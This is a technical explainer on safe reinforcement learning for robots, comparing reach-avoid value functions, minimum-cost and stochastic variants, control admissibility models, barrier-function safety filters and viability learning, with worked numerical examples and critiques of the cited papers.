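In the safe run, the robot is inside the target at step 3. Its target margin is then −0.5 and its worst failure margin so far is −0.3, so the larger of the two is −0.3. The earlier steps give 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so −0.3 is the lowest value. In the second run, the failure margin reaches 0.2 at step 1, and no later step can bring the maximum below that. The third run never gets closer to the target than half a metre.

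A designer could make the second run's weighted sum negative by raising the penalty above 10 or ending the episode at the collision. The reach-avoid value requires neither change, and it depends only on the best moment of a run, so a robot can't improve its score by circling.

However, the failed run that goes 20 centimetres into the failure set scores better than the one that stops safely half a metre from the target, which is a questionable ranking. If no safe arrival is possible, an agent that minimises this value will choose the collision. Multiplying the failure margin by 10 would reverse the order, since the collision would then score 2. The scale of the margins doesn't affect which runs count as successes, but it works like a weight when the agent chooses between failures.

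### Learning the value step by step

An agent can compute the value one step at a time, using the value of the best next state $s'$:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

Working backwards through the second run gives values of −0.5 at steps 3 and 2, then 0.2 at steps 1 and 0. The value at step 2 is good because the robot can still reach the goal from there without another collision. The collision at step 1 stops that value from passing back to the start.

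Repeating this update doesn't reliably shrink the errors in a learner's estimates, so Hsu and colleagues added a discount factor:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s),h(s)\} + \gamma\,\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V_\gamma(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

Here $\gamma$ acts as the probability that the run continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends immediately, and the current margins decide the result.

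Discounting makes the value more pessimistic. If the robot stays in the target after step 3, the safe run has a value of about −0.25 at its start when $\gamma$ is 0.99. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value is about 0.14, so the agent would wrongly class this start as hopeless. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted value can err only by rejecting starts from which a safe arrival is possible. Under mild conditions, the wrongly rejected region shrinks to nothing as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

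A designer has to solve the goal and safety problems together. Suppose the target lies behind a wall that spans the room. The robot could reach the target if it were free to hit the wall, and it could stay safe by stopping, so each problem has a solution on its own. Only a value computed for both requirements together shows that the robot can't reach the target safely.

### A particle among obstacles

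Hsu and colleagues compared this objective with a sum of sparse costs, using a simulated particle that had to reach a box without touching three obstacles or leaving the area. The particle moved upwards at a fixed speed and could only steer left or right. In the sum, a step cost −1 if it ended in the target, $\rho$ if it ended in the failure set, and nothing otherwise. They trained 50 agents for each version and tested them from 1,281 starting positions.

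The sum worked well only with a suitable penalty, $\rho = 1$. Even then, the particle often passed close to obstacles, while the reach-avoid agents stayed farther away because clearance affects their value. The paper reports success rates only in plots, which show the reach-avoid agents eventually succeeding more often than agents trained on the sum with $\rho = 1$, and learning much faster than those trained on the sum with $\rho = 0.1$.

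In another layout, two thin obstacles blocked the way to the target. When episodes continued after a collision, the sum gave correct results only for starting positions near the target, because a particle crosses a thin obstacle in few steps and so receives only a small total penalty. Ending the episode at a collision improved the results for starting positions at the sides, but particles starting below the obstacles still ran into them. The reach-avoid agents gave correct results for almost all starting positions.

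The reach-avoid agents had some advantages in the comparison besides their objective. They received distances to the target and obstacles at every step, while the other agents received a signal only on contact. Their discount factor was also higher, at 0.9999 compared with 0.95 for the sum. The sum might have done better with dense guidance and a higher discount factor. The test also doesn't show whether the reach-avoid objective prevents freezing, because the particle can't stop.

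### When the network is wrong

The guarantee about discounted values applies to exact values, but a neural network only approximates them. Hsu and colleagues checked the networks' predictions in three harder tasks by running the learned policies. A false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails. A false failure is a state from which the network predicts failure but the policy arrives safely.

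| Task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Car chased by another car | 23.3% | 6.7% |

False successes are the dangerous kind of error, and they were common in the two tasks with six state variables. Hsu and colleagues suggest that, before relying on the network's prediction, the system should simulate the learned policy from the current state and check whether it reaches the goal safely. For the two cars in the first rows, this check reduced false successes to zero by construction. However, it requires an accurate simulator while the system operates, which is hard to provide for a robot moving among strangers.

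Simulation also requires the right assumptions about how others will act. In the chase, the agent learned policies for both cars, and the simulated defender followed its own. The researchers sampled 500 starting states where the attacker had succeeded against this defender. They then tried 59,049 other action sequences for the defender, with a second round if the chase was still undecided. The simulated success was wrong in 33% of the sampled states.

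### Putting fuel, time and comfort back

Without discounting, every safe arrival with the same margins gets the same value, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The objective also leaves out energy use and jerky steering. In a *minimum-cost reach-avoid problem*, the agent should find the policy with the lowest total cost among those that reach the target safely. The cost per step can represent fuel, time or discomfort.

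So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding two numbers to the state. The flag $y$ starts at −1 and changes permanently to 1 if the robot enters the failure set. The budget $z$ starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each step. The robot then has to reach a state where

$$\max\{\ell(s),\ C\,y,\ -z\} \le 0$$

with $C$ any positive constant. This holds only if the robot is in the target, has never entered the failure set and hasn't overspent. Finding the cheapest safe policy then means finding the smallest starting budget that still allows success.

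Suppose two safe routes use 12 and 20 units of battery. A budget of 10 is too small for either, 15 is enough for the first, and 25 is enough for both. The method of So and colleagues trains a single policy with many random budgets. When the robot acts, a search repeatedly halves the range of possible budgets until it finds the smallest that works, here 12. The designer doesn't have to decide how much battery a safe arrival is worth.

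They also give an example where no fixed weight produces the correct behaviour. A robot starts at A or B with equal probability and chooses between left and right.

| Start and choice | Result | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | reaches a goal | 10 | 10 |
| A, right | reaches another goal | 20 | 20 |
| B, left | reaches a goal | 30 | 20 |
| B, right | reaches no goal | 0 | 0 |

Going left from both A and B always reaches a goal at the lowest cost. If the agent maximises reward minus $w$ times cost, it goes left from A only when $w$ is above 1 and left from B only when $w$ is below 2/3, so no single weight achieves both. But this conflict depends on a strange reward that gives the higher-cost goal at A twice as much as the lower-cost one. A different reward could fix the example, as So and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that choosing one requires knowing the best policy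 in advance. In this case, it only requires rewarding all goals equally. If every goal earned 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would work.

Their experiments are more convincing. They tried PPO with 75 combinations of goal reward, penalty for not being at the goal and cost weight, and their method achieved better trade-offs between cost and success than any of them. In simulated tasks that included walking robots, an aircraft and a drone in city winds, it cut costs by up to 57% compared with existing methods and reached the goal safely about as often. The drone learned to fly downwind at first, which got it to the goal sooner and with less energy.

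The comparison may have been unfair to some of the competing methods. The researchers set the constrained methods' cost limits at the new method's average cost, a third of it or a tenth of it, and the lowest limits may have been impossible to meet.

The printed figures for noise come from a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The new method and the best competitors succeeded every time. The new method's additional cost was 35.3, compared with 92.0 for the next best, a constrained method called RESPO. With large random disturbances to the motor commands, its cost rose to 132.9, not far below the 150.2 of an agent with a fixed weight. The pendulum task has no failure set, so these figures don't measure collision avoidance.

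Another weakness of the method is that, when success is impossible, a policy that stays safe without arriving can get the same value as one that crashes, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. The theory also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result.

### When the outcome is partly random

If people move unpredictably, there may be no policy that guarantees a safe arrival. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead require the agent to arrive safely with probability at least $p$, at the lowest expected cost. Where the agent can't achieve $p$, it tries to maximize the probability.

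Their method estimates this probability with a modified value. The target margin is $-M$ inside the target and positive elsewhere. The failure margin is $M$ inside the failure set and $-M$ elsewhere. The value of a policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}\Big\}$$

Pan and colleagues prove that if $V(s)$ is negative, the policy arrives safely with probability at least $-V(s)/M$. They call this lower bound a *reach-avoid probability certificate*. For example, if $V(s) = -0.8M$, the policy has at least an 80% chance of arriving safely.

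The certificate becomes weak on long routes. A robot that always arrives safely after $T$ steps has a value of $-\gamma^T M$. With a discount factor of 0.99, its certificate is 82% for a 20-step route, 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300 steps, although its true success rate is 100%. An agent that must certify a success rate of at least 50% would therefore reject the 100-step route.

To correct this, Pan and colleagues estimate the average discount over successful runs and divide by it:

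$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T \mid \text{safe arrival}\big], \qquad \hat p(s) = -\frac{V(s)}{M\,\phi(s)}$$

For the robot that always succeeds, $\phi$ is $\gamma^T$, so the corrected estimate is 100% for any length of route. But Pan and colleagues don't claim that the corrected number is a certified bound. The agent learns $\phi$ from its own successful runs, and if its estimate of $\phi$ is 20% too low, the estimated probability of success is 25% too high. The correction makes the estimate more useful for training but removes the guarantee.

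Pan and colleagues compared their method with that of So and colleagues in two simulated tasks without noise, giving both the same amount of training. A small robot moving among hazards arrived safely in 78.5% of runs with Pan and colleagues' method and 62.3% with So and colleagues' method. For an aircraft, the rates were 88.7% and 74.0%. In tests on a walking hopper and a two-legged runner with 10% noise in their actions, Pan and colleagues' method had lower costs and more safe arrivals than the other methods tested, including So and colleagues' method with twice the training. The hopper arrived safely in 94% of runs and the runner in 80%. These rates count both collisions and runs that never reached the target as failures.

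The required probability in these tests was only 50%. The agents exceeded it because the training method improves cost and success together where possible. This helps the results, but it means $p$ doesn't set the risk precisely. In the hopper task, setting $p$ to 0 produced an agent that hardly moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply for little extra success. The designer still has to find a useful setting, although a required success rate is easier to discuss than a collision penalty.

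### Safe after arrival, and more than one goal

The reach-avoid value does not depend on anything that happens after the robot reaches the target. Suppose the target is a line on the floor, and the robot crosses it too fast to stop before the wall behind it. The robot will crash, but the run still counts as a success under this objective. The objective is wrong for a robot that has to keep operating after it crosses the line, though it is acceptable if the run really ends there.

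Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, propose a *reach-always-avoid* objective, which requires the robot to reach the target and avoid the failure set forever. They prove that an agent can solve this problem in two stages. The agent first learns how well it can avoid failure from each state, then solves a reach-avoid problem in which reaching the target counts only if it can still avoid failure from there. In the example, the robot would have to brake before the line. Their simulated fighter jet learned to enter a target region without crashing afterwards.

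They also cover tasks where the agent must reach two goals, in either order. The agent first learns how to reach each goal separately. It then looks for a state in one goal from which it can reach the other. This matters for a hopper that could dive into the first target but then couldn't get up to reach the second.

These tasks require the agent to remember something about its past. A robot at a junction between two goals should go left if it has already visited the one on the right, but it can't tell from its position whether it has. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add to the state the best margin reached so far for each objective, and prove that no further history would help. Their theory assumes predictable dynamics. They report that their method succeeds more often, is safer and finishes faster than Lagrangian and earlier reach-avoid methods, with little or no tuning.

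### Keeping an ordinary reward under a safety cap

Many tasks have no single target. A delivery robot may need to maximise the number of parcels it delivers over a day, which is naturally a sum. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine an ordinary reward with a worst-moment measure of safety. Leaving out the disturbances that their version also handles, the combined value is

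$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,m\} + \gamma\,\min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $m$ is a safety margin that is negative in the failure set, and higher values are better. The safety value $Q_{\text{safe}}$ caps the total. While the expected reward is below the cap, the agent works on the task. Once the reward reaches the cap, earning more doesn't help, and the agent can improve its value only by becoming safer.

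The agent learns both values together but updates the safety value faster, so that this value keeps up with the robot's current policy. Rao and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, the process converges to policies that collect as much reward as possible while staying safe at all times, even under the worst disturbances. With neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, they report stable training and near-zero safety violations in tests.

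The cap compares a total reward with a distance, so the designer must put them on the same scale. Suppose the expected reward is 8 and the safety value is half a metre. At 10 points per metre, the cap is 5, which is below the expected reward, so the robot concentrates on safety. At 20 points per metre, the cap is 10 and the robot continues with the task. The cap falls to zero near the edge of the safe region under either scale, so the choice of scale mainly affects how early the robot becomes cautious.

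*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the two aims to separate controllers. An emergency controller tries to keep the robot in a set of safe states, and a regular controller tries to minimise the average running cost. Over a long run of $n$ steps, the chance of staying safe shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$. If $\Lambda$ is 0.9999, for example, the robot stays safe for 500 steps about 95% of the time. The emergency controller makes $\Lambda$ as large as possible, assuming that the regular controller acts as dangerously as it can.

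The regular controller then minimises cost as if the robot will stay safe indefinitely, by reweighting possible next states by how likely the robot is to survive from each. Because the cost is averaged only over surviving runs, it leaves out crashes, so the system relies mainly on the emergency controller to prevent them. Lin and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges and test it on a grid world and a simulated car.

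The proof assumes that the robot has some chance of getting from every safe state to every other safe state without failing, whatever policies it follows. A robot that can no longer stop before a wall has no such chance. The designer would have to exclude those states from the safe set, which requires knowing where a collision becomes unavoidable.

### What the designer still chooses

None of these objectives needs a collision penalty, but each depends on margins that someone has to write. So and colleagues multiplied distances to the target by factors such as 10 or 100, and set the target margin to −300 everywhere inside the target so that reaching it would still register after discounting. Margins are as easy to get wrong as rewards. In their appendix, the runner's target is centred 5 metres along the track at ground level, but the printed margin uses the distance from a point 2 metres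 along and 1.4 metres up, which is the hopper's target. This may only be a copying error in the paper, but in a program it would send the robot to the wrong place.

The discount factor must also be chosen carefully. Hsu and colleagues found that starting with a factor as high as 0.99 made learning extremely slow, while with a low factor the method rejects safe routes that take too long. In some experiments, they started at 0.8 and halved the gap between the factor and 1 after every 5% of training. A suitable schedule depends on the length of the routes, so it may have to change if the robot is moved to a larger building.

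A guarantee of never entering the failure set covers only what the designer put in that set. Hsu and colleagues measured the lunar lander's clearance from its centre, so its legs could touch the ground before the measured clearance counted as a failure. In So and colleagues' hopper task, the hazard is a strip 10 centimetres wide and only the position of the hopper's head counts, so a leg could pass through the hazard without counting as a failure.

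## How does learning a set of admissible actions separate safety from the goal?

An agent with a reach-avoid objective learns a single value for reaching the target safely, so it has to learn again when the target moves. Yu and colleagues separate safety from the goal by training a network to learn only which actions are admissible. A simple formula that ignores collisions then ranks those actions by how well they help reach the goal.

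They object that putting both aims into one reward leads to ad hoc tuning that depends heavily on the environment and on how densely agents fill it. A policy trained on such a reward also performs badly when the density changes, because it has learned the best actions for its training environment, and these can change quickly as density increases.

Suppose the best way for a robot to pass a second robot is to turn slightly left. If a third robot comes up on the left, the best action may become a hard right turn, and having learned to turn slightly left doesn't help the network. But the actions that would hit the second robot are still the same, and the third robot only adds more actions to avoid.

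### Choosing among the actions that remain

A *control admissibility model* (CAM) is a function $\phi(x,a)$ that scores action $a$ in state $x$. Its admissible set contains every action with a score of zero or more:

$$\Delta(\phi,x) = \{a : \phi(x,a) \ge 0\}$$

This set is the network's estimate of which actions are admissible, and it can be wrong. "Admissible" has another meaning in game-based synthesis, which models a robot's interaction with its surroundings as a game and computes a strategy for the robot. In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) call a strategy admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it, meaning that none does at least as well against every behaviour of the surroundings and better against some. Such strategies always exist, but a robot can run out of admissible actions in the sense used here.

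At each step, the agent samples a batch of candidate actions (2,000 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues) and drops those whose score $\phi$ is negative. It then takes the remaining action that the *preference function* $\omega$ ranks highest. If no actions remain, it ignores the goal and takes the candidate with the highest $\phi$.

The table gives invented scores for a robot with another robot in its way.

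| Candidate | Admissibility score φ | Preference ω | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | −0.4 | −1.0 | dropped |
| Slightly left | −0.1 | −1.2 | dropped |
| Left | 0.05 | −1.6 | chosen |
| Hard left | 0.3 | −2.3 | allowed |
| Brake | 0.6 | −3.0 | allowed |

The robot turns left. Braking has a much higher admissibility score, but that makes no difference once an action has passed. If the designer instead added the two scores, as $\omega + w\phi$, the robot would go straight ahead for any weight $w$ below about 0.67, turn slightly left for weights up to about 2.57, and brake for larger ones, so no weight would produce the same left turn.

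Now suppose more robots close in and the scores fall to −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.05 and −0.1. No candidate passes, so the robot turns hard left, which has the highest score. The size of $\phi$ affects the choice only when no candidate passes.

The designer supplies the preference function. For robot arms and cars, Yu and colleagues use minus the squared distance between the next state or position and the goal. For drones, they use minus the squared difference between the candidate action and the action of a standard controller that flies to the goal and ignores obstacles. A designer can change the goal, or the whole preference function, without retraining the CAM. But predicting the robot's next position requires knowing how it moves.

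Even simple preference functions can go wrong. One of the simulated cars has controls for both acceleration and steering. In the printed equations, its next position depends on its current speed and steering but not on its acceleration, so the preference function ranks speeding up and braking equally and would not favor setting off when the car is at rest. The cars did move in the tests, so either the randomly sampled accelerations were enough to move them or the code differs from the printed equations.

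### What the network learns from

Training needs only yes-or-no labels. After each action, the algorithm checks whether the next state is in the danger region, for example because the robot is too close to another robot. If it is, the algorithm labels the action inadmissible for the state in which it was taken. Otherwise, it labels the action admissible.

The network then adjusts its scores to reduce a loss with three terms. Let $R_0$ be the recorded state-action pairs labelled admissible, $R_d$ those labelled inadmissible, and $[z]_+$ the larger of $z$ and zero. The pair that follows $(x,a)$ on the recorded path is $(x',a')$. The loss is

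$$L = \frac{1}{|R_0|}\sum_{R_0}\big[m_1-\phi(x,a)\big]_+ + \frac{1}{|R_d|}\sum_{R_d}\big[m_2+\phi(x,a)\big]_+ + \frac{1}{|R_0|}\sum_{R_0}\big[m_3-\dot\phi(x,a)-\lambda\phi(x,a)\big]_+$$

where $\dot\phi(x,a)$ is approximated by $\phi(x',a')-\phi(x,a)$, $\lambda$ is a chosen constant, and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are small margins. For the cars, these were 0, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Part of the loss | When it is zero for a pair |
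|---|---|
| Admissible pairs | the score is at least 0 |
| Inadmissible pairs | the score is at most −0.02 |
| Consecutive pairs | the next score is at least $(1-\lambda)\phi(x,a) + 0.01$ |

The term for consecutive pairs encourages *forward invariance*, which means that an agent starting inside the admissible region never leaves it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and an action scores 0.4, the next one should score at least 0.21, so scores can fall towards zero but shouldn't cross it. If the first action scores −0.4, the next should score at least −0.19, so the term also pushes the agent back towards safety after a lapse.

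However, this term uses the agent's actual next action rather than the best one available. Suppose the agent acts safely and then makes an avoidable mistake. The loss pushes the safe action's score to at least 0 and the mistake's score to at most −0.02 but also, if $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, to at least 0.01. The network can't satisfy all three conditions, so it may score the safe action too low or the mistake too high. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and it may matter little when mistakes are rare.

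### Tracing a crash back to the mistake

The first labels mark actions as inadmissible too late, because a robot that can no longer stop before a wall still gets an admissible label for every step until it hits the wall. Yu and colleagues correct this after the episode by working backwards along the path. They relabel a state-action pair as inadmissible if the next pair is inadmissible and the network finds no action with a score of zero or more in the next state.

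Suppose the robot again drives towards a wide wall at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. It now receives a command every half second, and it coasts for four steps. The scores are invented examples of what a partly trained network might output.

| Step | Distance to the wall | First label | Best score in the next state | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 m to 2.9 m | admissible | 0.3, for braking | admissible |
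| 2 | 2.9 m to 1.9 m | admissible | −0.1 | inadmissible |
| 3 | 1.9 m to 0.9 m | admissible | −0.4 | inadmissible |
| 4 | 0.9 m to a crash | inadmissible | not needed | inadmissible |

Step 4 ends in the danger region. No action at 0.9 metres can save the robot, so the algorithm relabels step 3. No action at 1.9 metres can save it either, so the algorithm also relabels step 2. At 2.9 metres the robot could still have braked in time, so the algorithm does not relabel step 1. The robot's mistake was to coast at step 2. These labels match the true viability kernel.

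Each condition prevents a different error. If the algorithm relabelled every action before a crash as inadmissible, it would include the one at step 1. If it checked only the network's scores, it could mislabel actions that never led to harm when the network was poorly trained. Yu and colleagues wanted the network to lean towards rating actions admissible early on, so that the agent would keep exploring instead of ruling out nearly every action.

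An untrained network couldn't produce this table after one crash. If the robot brakes hard at 0.9 metres, it is still 2.5 centimetres from the wall half a second later, so braking there is labelled admissible at first. The network has to learn that every action fails from 2.5 centimetres before it can learn that braking fails from 0.9 metres. It learns which states are dangerous near the wall first, then farther away, over many episodes, and the robot has to crash in several different ways.

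### No sum of future rewards

In ordinary value learning, the target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which the agent's own network estimates. Using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. If the network overestimates the next state's value, the error spreads to earlier states, and the agent tends to pick out overestimates because it looks for the highest value.

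A CAM label records whether a crash followed an action and whether the agent could still avoid one after taking it. It doesn't require an estimate of the agent's future reward. An action that makes a crash unavoidable 50 steps later gets the same label as one that causes a crash immediately, whereas a discounted penalty would be smaller for the later crash.

Yu and colleagues call their training objective non-bootstrapped, which is not quite accurate because the relabelling depends on the network's own scores. If the network wrongly gives one action at 1.9 metres a score of 0.01, step 2 keeps its admissible label. If it wrongly gives every action at 2.9 metres a negative score, step 1 is relabelled inadmissible, and the published rules provide no way to reverse this. New experience from the same place still starts with a fresh label. Relabelling uses only the sign of the score, so small errors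 do no harm unless they change the sign.

### From three robots to a crowd

If two CAMs describe different dangers, an action has to pass both. Taking the lower score does this:

$$\phi_{\text{both}}(x,a) = \min\{\phi_1(x,a),\ \phi_2(x,a)\}$$

The minimum of the two scores is zero or more exactly when both scores are. An average can be positive even when one score is negative. For example, if an action scores 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 against three groups of robots, the average is about 0.07, so the action passes even though it is inadmissible against one group.

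Yu and colleagues use this to apply a CAM trained on few robots to many. Each robot's state is a graph that connects it to nearby robots and obstacles, with their relative positions. A *graph neural network* turns this graph into a summary that doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours. Except for the robot arms, training used three robots, so each had at most two others nearby.

In a denser crowd, the algorithm repeatedly picks small groups of neighbours like those in training until it has covered every neighbour at least once, so the network never has to evaluate a larger crowd than it was trained on. The algorithm scores each candidate action against each group and keeps each action's lowest score. By the paper's count, 512 robots with 2,000 candidates and at least 100 groups each would need about 100 million evaluations per time step. To save time, the program can stop scoring a robot's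 candidates once it has found some admissible ones, but it may then miss the admissible action that the robot's preference function ranks highest.

Using more groups makes the robot more cautious, since an extra group can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each of 100 groups wrongly rejected a good action 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 100 would accept it 37% of the time. Groups that share neighbours will tend to make the same errors, so the real figure should be higher. The robot also has many other candidate actions.

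A more basic problem is that a robot may be able to avoid any small group of other robots but not the whole crowd. Suppose a car can't stop and can only go left, straight on or right. If three other robots each block one of these directions, the car can avoid any two of them but not all three.

| Action | Against the robot on the left | Against the robot ahead | Against the robot on the right | Minimum |
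|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Straight on | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A robot that has to avoid only one of the other three has two safe actions. It has one if it has to avoid any two of them, and none if it has to avoid all three. Taking the minimum reveals this, but too late to help.

One step earlier, the minimum can be positive even for the action that leads into this trap. Each pair of neighbours leaves a way out on the next step, so the action is admissible against every pair and all its scores can be positive. Yu and colleagues correctly say that the true admissible set should lie inside the intersection of the sets for the small groups, but the intersection can also contain actions that lead into traps. They list deadlocks and states with very few safe actions among the method's limitations, which they attribute to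 the robots not communicating. They suggest a preference function that takes the whole group into account.

### Which errors remain

With a weighted sum, a large enough goal bonus can outweigh any collision penalty. This can't happen with a CAM, because the preference function only ranks actions already found admissible. Multiplying every preference by 1,000 therefore leaves the robot's choices unchanged. The robot can't collect points by circling or save time by crashing, and it has no reason to stand still when an admissible action would take it closer to the goal.

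But the robot can still choose an inadmissible action that the network has wrongly accepted. Suppose 1,000 of its 2,000 candidates are inadmissible and the network wrongly accepts one in a thousand of these. If the errors are independent, it accepts at least one inadmissible action 63% of the time. When the obstacle lies between the robot and the goal, the preference function may well rank that action first. In practice, errors probably cluster among actions that are nearly admissible, which would make them less dangerous. Still, choosing the most goal-directed action from a large sample tends to pick out the errors that matter most.

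The labels also hide a risk threshold when outcomes are partly random. The loss averages over admissible and inadmissible pairs separately. Ignoring the term for consecutive pairs, and assuming that the network can score each action independently, it gives an action a negative score if the share of tries labelled inadmissible is larger than

$$\frac{|R_d|}{|R_0|+|R_d|}$$

This is the share of all recorded pairs that are inadmissible. If 1% of the training data is inadmissible, the network rejects actions that fail more than 1% of the time. If training in a more crowded room raises that share to 10%, the network accepts actions that fail up to 10% of the time. The risk the robot accepts therefore depends on a number that nobody chose, although that number doesn't trade collisions against the goal.

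A robot can also stay safe but never reach the goal. If the preference function is the distance to the goal and the robot drives into a U-shaped dead end, it can get stuck because every way out takes it further from the goal. The designer still decides what counts as danger. A vacuum cleaner that senses collisions only at the front would label reversing into furniture as admissible.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

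Control engineers had already separated safety from the task. A *safety filter* watches the actions a controller proposes and overrides those that could lead to a failure. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, the viability kernel. A filter built on a smaller safe set can make the system freeze or nearly freeze. The paper gives the example of early self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic.

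Many filters use a *control barrier function* $h(x)$, which is zero or more in safe states (the opposite sign from the failure margin in the previous section). Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ when the controller applies command $u$. In each safe state, some command must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero, it may not fall at all. A filter of this kind, set out in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

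$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

For the robot and the wall, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance left after braking. At 2.5 metres and 2 metres per second, $h$ is 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.75 metres per second squared or more. With $\alpha = 4$, the filter lets it coast. Both settings are safe in theory if the robot can adjust its brakes continuously, but the designer's choice of $\alpha$ determines how early it starts to slow down.

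*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) writes out the set of commands that satisfy the condition, and this set is the closest counterpart to a CAM's admissible set. The term for consecutive pairs in the CAM loss is a step-by-step version of the same condition, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. For the drones, the preference function also has the same aim as the filter, since it picks the allowed action closest to an ordinary controller's.

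A barrier function scores states, so the filter needs the equations of motion to work out which commands are safe. A CAM scores actions directly and learns from experience, but its loss only encourages the agent to stay in the safe set on the paths it has tried. With a correct barrier function and model, the system provably never leaves that set.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim for something in between. They start with a policy that is safe but gets almost no reward, learn a model of the dynamics, and search for states where their learned barrier would fail. While exploring, the agent samples actions and takes one only if even the worst predicted next state is inside the certified region. If none qualifies, it uses a policy already certified as safe, whereas a CAM agent can only take its highest-scoring guess. Luo and Ma report no training violations on simple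 tasks with two to four state variables, though they don't claim a formal guarantee. They point out that methods which learn safety by contrasting safe and unsafe runs can't avoid violations during training, and this applies to CAMs too.

A filter may also have no safe action available. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the filter's optimisation may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the motors' limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists a fallback among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date estimates of the state. Filtered robots can also get stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted resting points and endless cycles in systems whose original controller would always reach the goal without the filter.

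One way to avoid getting stuck is to train the agent with the filter on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that with a perfect filter, the agent can do as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter replaces every inadmissible action with an admissible one and leaves the rest alone, so the filtered agent can do everything a safe agent can, and nothing else. The designer needs a reward for the task but no collision penalty. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the viability kernel and that the environment's rules don't change. A CAM's fixed preference function has no such guarantee, because it looks only one step ahead.

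Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The filter that relied on a network's estimate of safety let some violations through, though fewer than either comparison method. The filter that simulated each action and checked that the car could still stop allowed none in five training runs per task. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered agents. This supports separating safety from the task, but the second filter needed a simulator and a robot for which stopping is always safe.

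### Removing unsafe states layer by layer

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also pass yes-or-no labels backwards, but they use a fixed set of recorded data, so the robot doesn't have to crash during training. Their method uses a version of the elimination procedure described earlier, starting with the set $\mathcal{K}_0$ of states that aren't failures:

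$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : \text{some action is certain to lead to } \mathcal{K}_k\}$$

After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for at least $k$ steps. In the wall example, a robot that brakes hard from 0.9 metres stays safe for one step but not two, so round 2 removes that state. From 1.9 metres it stays safe for three steps, so round 4 removes that state. The state at 2.9 metres is never removed. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the viability kernel.

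In each round, a recorded transition gets the label 1 if it caused no violation and led to a state still in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. A new network then learns these labels. Because they are always 0 or 1, they don't shrink over long horizons as discounted values do.

Later rounds can remove a state that was wrongly kept, but they can't restore one that was wrongly removed, and its loss may cause the removal of the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore keep a state in round $k$ if the recording shows at least $k$ safe steps after it. Otherwise, they keep it only if the estimated chance that a recorded action there leads to safety is at least 10%. If braking is the only action that leads to safety from a state and the recorded drivers braked there 5% of the time, the method may discard that state.

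The method was tested on a simulated car that drives around a circular obstacle at constant speed, where the true kernel could be computed numerically. It wrongly accepted 0.42% of the unsafe states and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the safe ones. An earlier method with discounted values rejected 5.52% of the safe states but accepted none of the unsafe ones, a trade-off some designers would prefer.

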